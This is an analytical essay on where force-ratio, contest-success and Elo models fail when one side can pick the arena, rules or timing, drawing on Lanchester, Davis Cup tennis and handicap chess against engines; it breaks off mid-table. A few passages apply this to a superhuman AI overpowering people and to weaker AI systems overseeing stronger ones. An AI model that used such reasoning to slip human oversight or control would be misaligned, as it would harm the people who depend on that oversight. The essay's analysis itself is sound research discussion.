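# Limits of force-ratio and rating models when one side can choose the contest

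## What force-ratio and rating models hold fixed

Force-ratio models, contest success functions and rating systems forecast the result of a contest from a gap between the two sides in numbers, spending or skill. The forecast may be a winner, a share of a prize or a probability. Military analysts use force-ratio models to compare armies and fleets, economists use contest success functions to model lobbying and advertising, and chess federations use ratings to rank players. The three traditions developed separately, but all assume that the two sides fight the contest that the formula describes.

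The assumption of a fixed contest fails when one side can choose the contest. That side may pick different ground, decline to fight, get the rules changed, or use its opponent's resources. This raises the question of whether a more skilful side with such choices would win more or less often than the formulas predict. Military writers have long asked a similar question about weak armies facing strong ones. A newer version comes from the argument that a superhuman AI would defeat people because nothing would confine it to a fixed contest.

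A *fixed-contest model* is any model that predicts the winner from the two sides' strength or skill while holding constant the players, the arena, the rules, the winning condition and who owns which resources. The *arena* is the setting of the contest, such as a type of game, a terrain, a market or a time limit. The *winning condition* is the rule that determines what counts as victory for each side.

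### Three formulas

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known force-ratio model in articles in 1914 and collected them in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). In his model, two forces exchange aimed fire, and each loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If Blue has b units of fighting value M, and Red has r units of value N, then Blue's loss rate is proportional to N·r and Red's to M·b. M·b² − N·r² therefore stays constant while both forces shrink, and the side that starts with the larger term still has units left when the other has none. This result is called the square law because a force's fighting strength equals the quality of its units times the square of their number. A force half the size of its enemy therefore needs units four times as good to match it. Similarly, if one machine-gunner does the damage of sixteen riflemen, replacing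 a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, because 16 × 250² equals 1,000², rather than the 63 that dividing 1,000 by 16 would suggest.

Lobbying and advertising seldom end in annihilation, so economists wanted a smoother model. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from what the two sides put in. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey for control engineers, presents the most studied version, the Tullock function, which economists first used for rent-seeking (the pursuit of gain through political favour). A side that spends x against y has a chance of winning, or a share of the prize, equal to x/(x + y), so spending twice as much as the rival gives a two in three chance. The economist Stergios Skaperdas later derived a wider family, f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)) with f any increasing function, from a few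 axioms, including that the players' names make no difference. With f(x) = x², the same two-to-one advantage gives a four in five chance.

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The world federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. Each player carries a number, and the *rating gap* D is the difference between two players' numbers. The higher-rated player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

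expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In Elo's formula, a gap of 200 points gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.76. A gap of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of 10 to 1, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The formula is a contest success function of the kind Skaperdas described, with 10^(rating/400) in place of f(x), so the two tend to have the same problems.

### The constants behind the formulas

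| Held fixed | Square law | Contest success function | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays | Two forces, no late arrivals | Two players | Two players from one rating pool |
| Where | Open ground, every unit in range | A given contest or set of contests | The board, from the usual starting position |
| When | Both forces engage in full at once | Both sides commit at the same time | At the appointed hour, under a set time limit |
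| By which rules | Aimed fire at constant rates | The function itself | The Laws of Chess |
| For which win | The enemy's annihilation | The prize, or a share of it | Checkmate, resignation, a loss on time; half for a draw |
| Who owns what | Units fight for their own side until they fall | Each side spends only its own budget | Equal material, each player's own clock |

Lanchester wrote that training and morale can no more be put into an equation than the quality of wine can be judged from its weight, and he based unit value only on weapons. He also limited his result to fighting "in the open", because a large force cannot bring its guns to bear on a small one that has hidden or dug in.

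In one of his examples, 100 men with machine-guns fight 1,200 with rifles, and the winner depends on the range. At long range, where each side can only fire into the area that the other occupies, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every machine-gunner and must lose the fight. At short range, where each man can be targeted individually, the square law applies again. Even if the riflemen lose half their number while closing in, they arrive with a strength of 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000, and win. Here the larger side has the choice that matters, and it gains by forcing close combat even if it takes very heavy losses.

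Changing the winning condition can also shift the odds, even if neither side gains resources or skill. In the classic Colonel Blotto game, which Paarporn and Marden survey, two players divide fixed budgets among several sites, and the higher bid wins each site. With equal budgets, each player can expect half the total value. But if one player must hold every site and the other needs to take only one, as when a defender guards a computer network, then with ten sites and equal budgets the defender keeps the network safe only 5 per cent of the time. Both results come from a variant in which players need to stay within budget only on average, which makes the mathematics tractable.

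### Why the numbers fit, and where they stop fitting

The people who built these models were right to hold conditions fixed, because otherwise nobody measuring skill could tell whether a good result came from the player or from the conditions. In Elo's system, a player's rating changes after each game by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, 10 for the strongest players. A player who keeps scoring higher than expected gains points until the expected score matches the actual results. The rating therefore summarizes results in one kind of contest, and it is a sensible tool for predicting the next contest of that kind.

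A standard chess rating covers only a narrow kind of game. Under the regulations in force until the end of 2021, FIDE admitted a game to its standard list only if it followed the Laws of Chess (or FIDE's rules for hybrid competitions), and a game with a player rated 2200 or above had to allow each side at least 120 minutes. Rapid and blitz chess have separate lists; under the rapid and blitz regulations of FIDE (2021), a rapid game gives each player more than 10 and less than 60 minutes. Federations keep the lists apart because strength at one speed is an imperfect guide to strength at another. The games that count towards a rating can also get shorter while the rating keeps its name. ChessBase's *FIDE launches pilot project to test "Fast Classic" for standard rating* (2025) describes three events that counted towards the standard list with 45 minutes a player plus 30 seconds a move, or about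 75 minutes each over a sixty-move game.

Even when the rules are fixed, a rating depends on who plays whom and how often. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when a clear order exists. In a made-up example, suppose player A beats both B and C 55 times in 100, and B beats C 95 times in 100. A is the best of the three, since A beats each of the others more often than not. But if all pairs meet equally often, A scores 55 per cent overall and B scores 70, and the fitted Elo ratings put B about 77 points above A. If A and C never meet, the same win rates put A about 35 points above B.

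Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever the true chances of winning do not come from a single additive skill number, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings. Games that run in a circle, like rock-paper-scissors, are the extreme case. They also prove that for any one way of pairing, the ratings have a unique resting point. I take the two results together to be the mathematical form of this section's warning that the procedure always produces ratings, but those ratings are specific to the contests that produced them.

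Players can exploit a rating system by choosing weak opponents, and some have. Until October 2025 FIDE counted any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, which capped the favourite's expected score at 0.92. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* shows that a grandmaster with a K of 10 therefore gained at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent. Without the cap, FIDE's table gives a 2650 grandmaster an expected score of 100 per cent against a 1900 player, so the grandmaster gains nothing by winning and loses 5 points by drawing or 10 by losing. Chess.com's report, *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025), quotes FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, as saying that Hikaru Nakamura's games had prompted the change but that at least five more players of that level had regularly played strings of very low-rated opponents.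 The grandmaster David Howell thought the reform short-sighted and said that such "farming" had never been a big issue. The reform applies to about 70 players, according to the press release in ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations*.

A model *understates* an advantage if the abler side would win more often than the model predicts, and *overstates* it if the abler side would win less often. The capped formula understated the grandmasters' advantage over club players. They therefore gained rating points from those games without having to play better chess, and the resulting ratings, if anything, overstated their chances against other grandmasters.

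### Choosing the game

*Choosing the game* means selecting or changing something that a fixed-contest model holds constant, rather than playing well within the given contest. Most of what follows concerns four ways of doing this: picking the arena, refusing or delaying the fight, changing the rules or the winning condition, and turning the opponent's resources against them.

If Anna's chess rating is 200 points higher than Ben's, her expected score against him is 0.76. She earned that rating partly by spotting forks, steering into openings her opponents disliked, and swapping queens against players who handled endgames badly. Adding a bonus to the 0.76 because she can do the same to Ben would count those skills twice.

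Now suppose she proposes five-minute games because Ben thinks slowly, or Scrabble because he spells badly. She is then choosing the contest, and the 0.76 no longer applies. Choosing an opening is similar, but the rules of the rated game already allow that choice.

Anna refuses or delays the fight if she cancels, citing a cold, and suggests next Thursday, when Ben will have just come off a night shift. A waiting move on the board also delays the fight, but it uses up her turn and Ben can then use his.

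She might instead persuade Ben that a draw should count as a win for Black, and then take Black. The rating gap isn't enough to work out how much this change in the winning condition is worth. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, in which case the new rule gains her nothing. It could equally mean 52 wins and 48 draws, in which case she would win every game under the new rule. (Black's slight disadvantage would lower her score a little in both cases.) Playing for a draw under the ordinary rules gets her the usual half point.

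Ben's opponent would be turning his resources against him if she got his training partner to lend her Ben's notebook of prepared openings. Pinning Ben's knight so that it blocks his own king also uses something of his against him, but the knight remains Ben's and the rules allow pins.

Whether a clever plan counts as playing the game well or choosing the game depends on the model. Lanchester analysed Nelson's plan for Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish. If the fleets fight in the usual parallel lines, the square law gives 40² = 1,600 against 46² = 2,116, and the British lose. Nelson proposed to attack half of the enemy line, 23 ships, with 32 of his own, while his other 8 held off the remaining 23. The totals are then 32² + 8² = 1,088 against 23² + 23² = 1,058, a small British advantage. (These figures come from the memorandum; on the day 27 ships met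 33.) Someone who applies the square law to the two whole fleets would say that Nelson chose the game, because he changed which ships fought which, and when, while someone who rates admirals on their record in whole battles would say that he played well. Anyone who claims that skill "goes beyond" a model therefore needs to say which model, and in a *rich domain*, where the options are too many and too irregular to list, people will disagree about what the model left out.

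### The abler side and the larger side

The *abler side* is the one with more skill or intelligence, whatever its resources, and the *larger side* is the one with more material resources, whatever its skill. The two are easy to confuse, and historically the same side has often been both, but a side can also be only one or neither. Nelson's fleet, for example, was the smaller one but, in Lanchester's judgement, the better one in seamanship and gunnery.

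Most of the historical evidence on choosing the contest concerns small armies that beat large ones, and it does not apply directly to the more capable side. Small armies win for many reasons besides skill, such as knowing the country, caring more about the outcome, or facing an enemy that has another war to fight. Historians also have more reason to write about the outnumbered force that won than about the many that lost as expected, so a collection of famous upsets does not show how often such forces win.

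A less obvious difficulty is that the two sides have different amounts of room to improve. At odds of 10 to 1, the underdog's expected score is 0.09, so almost any disturbance of the contest helps it, and a coin toss would raise its score to 0.5. The favourite starts at 0.91, so it can gain at most 0.09 and would fall to 0.5 in a coin toss. An outnumbered army therefore has good reason to leave the fixed contest even when it has no particular talent for the new one. An abler side that is already winning should leave only for an arena where its skill counts for at least as much. The most important case is probably the abler side with fewer resources, which has poor odds in the fixed contest and might be able to use its skill to find a better one.

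Force-ratio models are also least reliable when there is a large gap in ability between the two sides. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, an article on Lanchester from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives an example in which 20 aircraft beat 10 of equal quality with 17 left, and beat 10 that are twice as good with 14 left. The larger force therefore loses three more aircraft when the smaller force's quality doubles. But the article cautions that the models work best when the two sides' weapons are about equally effective, and a large gap in ability may rule that out.

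The mechanism does carry over from the small armies, since a force that refused battle and survived shows that refusing can reverse a forecast. Whether refusing would also help the abler side depends on its power to choose and its judgement to choose well, which the upsets rarely separate. Skill supplies judgement, while power may come from speed, secrecy, money or position. Lanchester's 1,200 riflemen had that power through numbers alone.

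For each of the four operations, the starting presumption is that the fixed-contest model understates how well the abler side will do. A side that can stay in the old contest or move to a new one, and judges correctly between them, never does worse than it would have without the choice. The presumption no longer holds if moving takes significant time or resources, if the abler side misjudges the new contest, or if its opponent can also choose.

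## Choosing the arena when skill differs between arenas

If Anna's rating is 200 points above Ben's at chess, Scrabble and tennis, she gains nothing by choosing among them. Choosing the arena helps only when the rating gap differs between arenas, and it helps more when the differences are larger. Both players have a racket and a set of tiles, so resources don't matter here, and the abler side is the one with more skill on average.

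A gap can also change with the opponent while the arena stays the same. People who rate game-playing programs have studied this closely, and some of their mathematics also applies to the choice of arena.

### Players who beat each other in a circle

A game is *transitive* if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. It is *cyclic* if its players form a loop in which each usually beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo's formula requires more than transitivity, because it multiplies odds. Suppose A beats B 60 times in 100, and B beats C 60 times in 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing, so the formula gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, or 69 wins in 100. If C instead beats A 60 times in 100, no set of ratings can fit all three results. The three players end up with the same rating, and the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning in every pairing.

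In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues looked at a loop of this kind among three Go programs. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which proposes moves. The third was Zen. The table gives the first-named program's share of wins, with the forecasts from Elo and from *multidimensional Elo*, which the paper introduced.

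| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo ratings favour the wrong program in two of the three pairings. Multidimensional Elo, in its simplest form, gives each player two numbers, a and b, besides the rating r. The forecast for player i against player j then depends on (r_i − r_j) + (a_i·b_j − b_i·a_j). Ordinary Elo uses only the first bracket. If a and b give the position of a hand on a clock face, the adjustment is zero when two players' hands point in the same or opposite directions, and largest when they are at right angles. Across eight programs (seven versions of AlphaGo, and Zen), the overall error fell from 0.85 to 0.35. The closer fit is not very surprising, because multidimensional Elo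 had 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings.

Bertrand and colleagues proposed a different repair, the *disc decomposition*. Its main part gives each player a strength u and a consistency v, and calculates the chance that i beats j by putting x = v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j) into the curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Higher consistency makes a player more likely to beat weaker opponents and more likely to lose to stronger ones. In the earlier example, where the best player was rated too low, A beats B and C 55 times in 100, and B beats C 95 times. Strengths of 12, 6 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.034, 1 and 0.5, reproduce all three results and rank A first. A's low consistency keeps all of A's games close to even.

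Any table of winning chances can be split into a sum of pieces like this one, at most one of which is transitive. The largest piece therefore indicates whether a game is mainly transitive or mainly cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues applied this method to 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the largest piece was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

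Neither repair is completely reliable. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) constructed a transitive game that the disc decomposition splits into only cyclic parts. In their tests on samples of 50 to 100 players from nine games, Elo ratings favoured the right player in 71 to 93 per cent of pairings, depending on the game. The two repairs did so in 91 to 99 per cent, and their own method, which uses a neural network, in 95 to 99 per cent.

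The extra numbers also have to be estimated from games. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested eight sets of real results and rejected the model behind Elo in every one. Yet when they forecast each game from the earlier ones, Elo and its close relatives beat the richer systems in six of the eight: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and the board game Renju. Each of those six sets had thousands of players, who averaged between 39 and 201 games each, depending on the set. The richer systems forecast better in the card game Hearthstone, which had 27 competitors with about 4,600 games each. Anyone trying to work out which arenas she is strong in faces the same shortage of data. After two games of Scrabble and one of backgammon, Anna's general record is probably still a better guide to her skill at both than those three games are.

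### Fewer circles near the top

Loops are more common at some levels of skill than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that height that beat one another in loops. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where many styles work against some opponents and fail against others, and narrows again towards the best play.

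One argument for this picture is a proof that a game contains a loop of at least 2^n strategies if each player can send the other n bits of information through ordinary moves while the result is still open. In the proof, each strategy signals its own number, reads its opponent's, and then plays to win or lose according to a table. In Go, where players can signal by placing stones on their own half of the board, n is about 1,000 or more. Nobody would play like this, as the paper more or less concedes, so the proof shows that very long loops exist but not that players encounter them.

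The paper's other evidence comes from nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. For most of them, the researchers made about 1,000 programs by varying how deeply a standard search looked ahead, and added some that tried to lose. They then found the mix of programs that no other program could beat on average, set its members aside as the first cluster, and repeated the procedure on the rest. Clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the highest and lowest skill levels. Some games invented by theorists, such as Colonel Blotto, did not fit this pattern.

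Programs with adjustable search depth may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) with a collection of more than a billion human games from two chess sites. Circles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, and less common at higher and lower ratings. Most Lichess players are also in that band, and the researchers suggest that people get stuck there because beating one style of opponent does not help against the next. That is plausible, but the overlap alone can't establish it. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of xiangqi (Chinese chess), also found that circles were most common in the middle of the skill range, using more than 10,000 human games.

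Within a single game, an opponent who picks a style to suit the occasion should trouble a middling player more than an excellent one, although specially trained attackers have beaten some of the best Go programs. But a change of arena moves both players to a different spinning top. A grandmaster near the tip at chess may be in the wide middle at Scrabble.

### What a free choice is worth

Balduzzi and colleagues also treated tasks as opponents, which leads to a simple model of arena choice. A program's score on a task is the program's average skill, minus the task's difficulty, plus a remainder for how well the program suits the task. When two programs face the same task, its difficulty cancels, so the gap between their scores is the difference in average skill plus the difference in remainders.

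Let the rating gap in arena j be g + e_j, where g is the abler side's average lead and e_j is the amount by which arena j favours it (a negative e_j favours its opponent). Suppose there are n arenas and the e_j are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A side that knows every e_j picks the arena that favours it most.

The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages m_n, which is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The abler side's expected gap is therefore g + s·m_n if it chooses the arena and g − s·m_n if its opponent does.

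With ten arenas and s = 200, choosing the arena is worth 308 points to the side that chooses. The table shows the more skilled side's expected score at the expected gap, for a small lead and a large one.

| Who picks the arena | Gap if g = 100 | Score | Gap if g = 800 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (average arena) | 100 | 64% | 800 | 99% |
| The abler side | 408 | 91% | 1,108 | 99.8% |
| Its opponent | −208 | 23% | 492 | 94% |

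With the small lead, who chooses the arena affects the result more than who is better. A fixed-contest model predicts 64 per cent for the abler side, which is 27 points too low if that side chooses and 41 points too high if the opponent does. Averaging over the possible gaps, instead of using the expected gap, changes the three scores from 64, 91 and 23 per cent to about 61, 90 and 25 per cent.

With the large lead, the choice matters much less to the abler side, which nearly always wins anyway. But it still raises the opponent's expected score more than fivefold, from 1 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. That could matter a great deal if even one loss would be unacceptable to the abler side.

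The opponent's advantage grows slowly as more arenas become available. To cancel an 800-point lead with s = 200, the opponent would need m_n to reach 4, which takes nearly 20,000 independent arenas. A rich domain might offer that many settings, but they are unlikely to all be independent.

### How much of the gain survives in practice

Arenas usually resemble each other, so someone who is unexpectedly good at blitz chess is probably good at rapid chess too. If every pair of e_j has correlation ρ, the gain from choosing is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because anything the arenas share affects them all equally and gives no reason to prefer one. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the gain from 308 points to 218. In the small-lead case, the abler side then scores 86 per cent if it chooses the arena and 34 per cent if its opponent does.

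The gain also depends on how well the chooser knows which arena suits it. If its estimates of the e_j have correlation r with the true values, it keeps a fraction r of the gain, and at r = 0 it is picking at random. The gap depends on both players' skills, so knowing its own strengths is not enough for a perfect choice. If the two players' skills vary equally and independently, a chooser that knows its own strengths exactly and nothing about its opponent's has r = 0.71, and its gain with independent arenas is again 218 points.

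Professional video-game teams seem to gain less than they could from choosing the arena. Before a match of Counter-Strike, a team shooting game, the two teams ban and pick maps from a fixed list. In *Bandit Modeling of Map Selection in Counter-Strike*, Petri, Stanley and colleagues (2021) studied more than 25,000 of these decisions in over 3,500 matches and found that teams both banned and picked badly. They estimated that better choices could raise an evenly matched team's chance of winning by 19.8 per cent. This is worth about 70 rating points if it means a rise from 50 to about 60 per cent, or about 145 if it means a rise of 19.8 percentage points, to about 70 per cent. The estimate comes from a statistical model of past matches, and a rival that noticed the new policy would presumably change its own bans.

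Another assumption is that every arena offers the same prize. An arena that raises the abler side's score from 64 to 91 per cent is worth moving to only if its prize is at least 70 per cent as large as the original arena's. If a war would continue whatever the result of a chess match, an army of chess masters gains nothing from scoring 91 per cent at chess.

The Davis Cup, tennis's team competition between countries, is close to a natural experiment because hosts have usually chosen the surface and hosting does not depend on skill. Either the stronger or the weaker side can be the one choosing. Figures in Tennis Abstract's *How Argentina’s Road Warriors Defied the Davis Cup Home-Court Odds* imply that hosts won 123 of 196 ties in the first three rounds, compared with about 107 implied by its forecasts. The difference is worth roughly 60 rating points. It includes the effects of the crowd,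 travel and everything else about playing at home, so the surface alone may be worth less. Even 60 points is far below the 308 in the worked case, as one might expect when there are only a few surfaces and professionals practise on all of them.

Tennis Abstract's *Is Davis Cup About the Chalk?* used separate ratings for each surface and counted upsets in 26.4 per cent of 352 Davis Cup matches and 25.6 per cent of 1,853 Grand Slam matches. In a comment under the post, its author attributes most of the supposed home advantage to surface preference. The similar upset rates fit the idea that a rating specific to the arena already accounts for most of what the host gains by choosing it. The support is weak, because a home advantage unrelated to surface would help favourites as well as underdogs, and the two effects on the number of upsets could cancel.

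In 2014 the United States hosted Britain in San Diego and laid a clay court in a baseball stadium. An AP report in the NZ Herald quotes a US Tennis Association official as saying Andy Murray, then the Wimbledon champion, and his teammates would have trouble on clay. Britain won, according to the ITF's *2022 davis cup finals day 2 tie preview notes* (2022). One result can't show whether the choice was a mistake, because even a side with a 91 per cent chance of winning loses about one time in eleven.

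### How uneven AI systems are

For AI systems, the value of choosing the task depends on how large s is relative to g. Suppose one general factor accounts for a share v of the differences in skill between systems across tasks, and the rest is specific to each combination of system and task. For two systems picked at random, s is then √((1 − v)/v) times the typical general gap. If v is 80 per cent, s is half that gap. Even with a general factor this strong, choosing among ten independent tasks would let the system that is behind overall recover 77 per cent of the deficit. It would recover all of the deficit if v were below about 70 per cent.

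Any estimate of v depends on which systems are in the sample. A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones contains large general gaps, so v comes out high. v could be much lower among rivals released in the same month, even if s is the same.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer, produces the best-known single rating of these models. Tang and colleagues analysed its votes on 129 models, with about 23,000 comparisons for each. Their test rejected the one-number model here too, but using more numbers per model did not improve forecasts. On a measure of forecast error where guessing 50 per cent every time scores 0.693, Elo scored 0.6607, a system with several numbers per model 0.6611, and a separate estimate for every pair of models 0.6619. With so many comparisons, a shortage of data probably doesn't explain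 why the richer systems did no better. There seem to have been few strong circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, among these models, which date from early 2025 or before.

That finding is less relevant to unevenness across tasks than it might appear. Visitors choose the questions, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo uses wins and losses without any information about the task. The rating summarizes a model's results on whatever mix of questions people asked. A model could be far ahead of a rival at programming and far behind it at poetry, and a single rating for each would still forecast the next vote about as well as any method that ignores the question. If the rival could restrict the contest to poetry, the forecast would fail.

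Averages over benchmarks have the same weakness, and their results depend on who chooses the benchmarks. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, which treats the selection of programs and tasks as a game and weights them by its equilibrium, so adding copies of an easy task doesn't change the result. When they applied it to scores on Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs of 2018. Those programs are long out of date, but the method can still help assess how a system would do if someone else picked the tasks.

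*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, from a study of how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. The researchers had language models play four games, fitted ratings to the results, and calculated how often oversight would succeed through a chain of intermediate systems. At a general gap of 400 points, the weaker side's success rate was 9.4, 10.0 and 13.5 per cent in three of the games and 51.7 per cent in the fourth, a form of debate. Under Elo's formula, these rates correspond to gaps of about 394, 382, 323 and −12 points, with a standard deviation of about 190, close to the 200 of the worked case. The conversion is rough because each rate can combine several steps of oversight. Debate also accounts for most of the spread, and without it the standard deviation is about 40.

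Engels and colleagues also found that skill in a game rises with general skill at a rate that differs from game to game. If the same is true of arenas, s grows along with g. The worked case kept s at 200 while g grew from 100 to 800, so this finding weakens its conclusion that a large lead makes the choice of arena matter less. If s is a quarter of g, an opponent who picks among ten independent arenas removes well over a third of the abler side's lead, whatever its size. If s is above about 65 per cent of g, the opponent can expect to turn any lead into a deficit.

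## How much skill is worth against extra material: evidence from handicap chess

The side that cannot choose the contest may still have more material. So far the players have started with equal pieces, so the formulas have only had to account for skill. In *odds chess*, the more skilled player starts without some of their pieces, which gives the opponent more material. Chess suits this comparison unusually well because skill and material both already have numerical scales. Ratings measure skill, and players usually count a pawn as 1 point of material, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

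The simplest way to forecast a handicap game is to give each missing piece a fixed value in rating points, subtract it from the rating gap and put the result into Elo's formula. This works only if a piece's value stays roughly the same from one pairing to the next. For a missing queen, published results imply values from about 1,200 to about 2,800 points.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how much extra material an ordinary player needs against a superhuman one. He is a casual online player who estimates his rating at about 1100 on the FIDE scale. His opponent was Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with an estimated rating of 3549. At even material, Elo's formula gives him 1 chance in 1.3 million.

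| Stockfish plays without | His results | His score | Implied price in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 1 loss in 10 games | about 90% | 2,800 |
| Two bishops | Wins and losses in turn | about 50% | 2,450 |
| A rook | About 20 losses before a draw, then about 30 more games before a win | about 2% | 1,800 |

The last column starts from the 2,449-point gap between the two ratings. Elo's formula predicts a 90 per cent score for a player 382 points ahead, so the queen moved him from 2,449 points behind to 382 ahead.

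Two bishops count for only one point more than a rook, but they made a far bigger difference. titotal attributes this to the rook normally sitting in the corner until late in the game. During the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish at equal material, and by the time his extra rook came into play he had usually lost most of his lead.

How many rating points extra material is worth also depends on how good the players are. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master (the title below grandmaster, typically held at around 2400). Kaufman, rated about 2400, breaks even with students rated 1800 when he gives them a knight, which makes the knight worth 600 points. A knight is worth 200 points between players rated 1100 and 900, and it might be worth 50 for an average eight-year-old, because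 one of the children will probably blunder a piece anyway.

On Kaufman's scale, a player of titotal's strength should gain little from extra material, but the table shows him gaining an enormous amount. Both could be right, because Stockfish earned most of its rating against other programs, and the extra skill that separates a 3549 rating from a 2700 rating may do little to help it trick an amateur when it starts without a queen.

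titotal drew a conclusion about AI. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos on AI safety, had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and had argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur will lose. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can win, and that people who caught a rogue AI early might have a comparable advantage in resources. He was careful about the limits of this. He did not claim to know what would count as a queen in such a conflict, and he thought that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

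Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It searches for the best move against the best defence, and from a queen down every move loses against the best defence. It therefore doesn't especially favour the move most likely to confuse an amateur, and may readily swap pieces. Its developers also didn't prepare it for games that start without a queen. titotal had partly anticipated this objection, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by picking traps to suit the opponent.

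### An engine built for fallible opponents

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers have since run something close to the experiment the objection called for. They began with ordinary networks and a setting called *contempt*, which makes the program evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024) reports that, without its queen, this version performed at about 1800 on the rapid list of Lichess, where ratings run higher than FIDE's. titotal was rated 1600 on that list, so his 90 per cent score against Stockfish without a queen implies that it was playing at about 1220. Leela was nearly 600 points better with the same handicap, although some of the difference may come from the clock, since titotal does not mention playing under one.

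Ordinary networks had trouble with unfamiliar positions. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play worsened quickly as more pieces were removed, and missing bishops caused the most trouble. The network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there. The team therefore trained new networks using knight-odds games between the old version of Leela and a program that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024). The new network then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, in games of 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters.

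Some of Leela's moves in these games are bad by ordinary standards. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, explains them with an analogy to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but also gains nothing against someone who always throws rock. Always throwing paper beats that person but loses to scissors. Leela takes a similar risk when it retreats a knight to avoid a trade or sets up a pawn structure that few people have studied. An opponent of its own strength would punish either choice. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote of an early version that finding the best moves mattered much less than creating and keeping tension, even if this meant sacrificing a pawn or two on top of the handicap.

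The search also had to change. Leela picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, spending most of its effort on the moves that look best for whichever side is to play. The longer it searches, the closer the imagined opponent comes to perfect play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to keep that opponent fallible.

Suppose a trap gives Leela a 90 per cent chance of winning if the human falls for it and 5 per cent otherwise, while a quiet move gives 20 per cent whatever the human does. In its first ten looks at the trap, the search tries the tempting reply six times and the correct one four times. An ordinary search then tries the correct reply nearly every time, so the trap's value falls towards 5 per cent and Leela plays the quiet move. Joshi's search freezes the opponent's choices at six to four, so the trap keeps a value of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56 per cent and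 Leela sets it. Leela's own moves still get the full search.

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary search does worse when it examines 20,000 positions a move than when it examines 800, although the extra searching would make it stronger in normal chess. The same change can therefore increase the rating gap in one kind of contest and reduce it in another. If the percentages are treated as expected scores, Joshi's search is worth about 160 rating points at 800 positions and nearly 450 at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against people online.

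### Results against masters and grandmasters

The specially trained Leela has played a series of strong opponents since then. In the table, "3+2" means that the human started with three minutes and gained two seconds with each move. Leela moved quickly in all of these games.

| Date | Leela plays without | Human's time | Opponents | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
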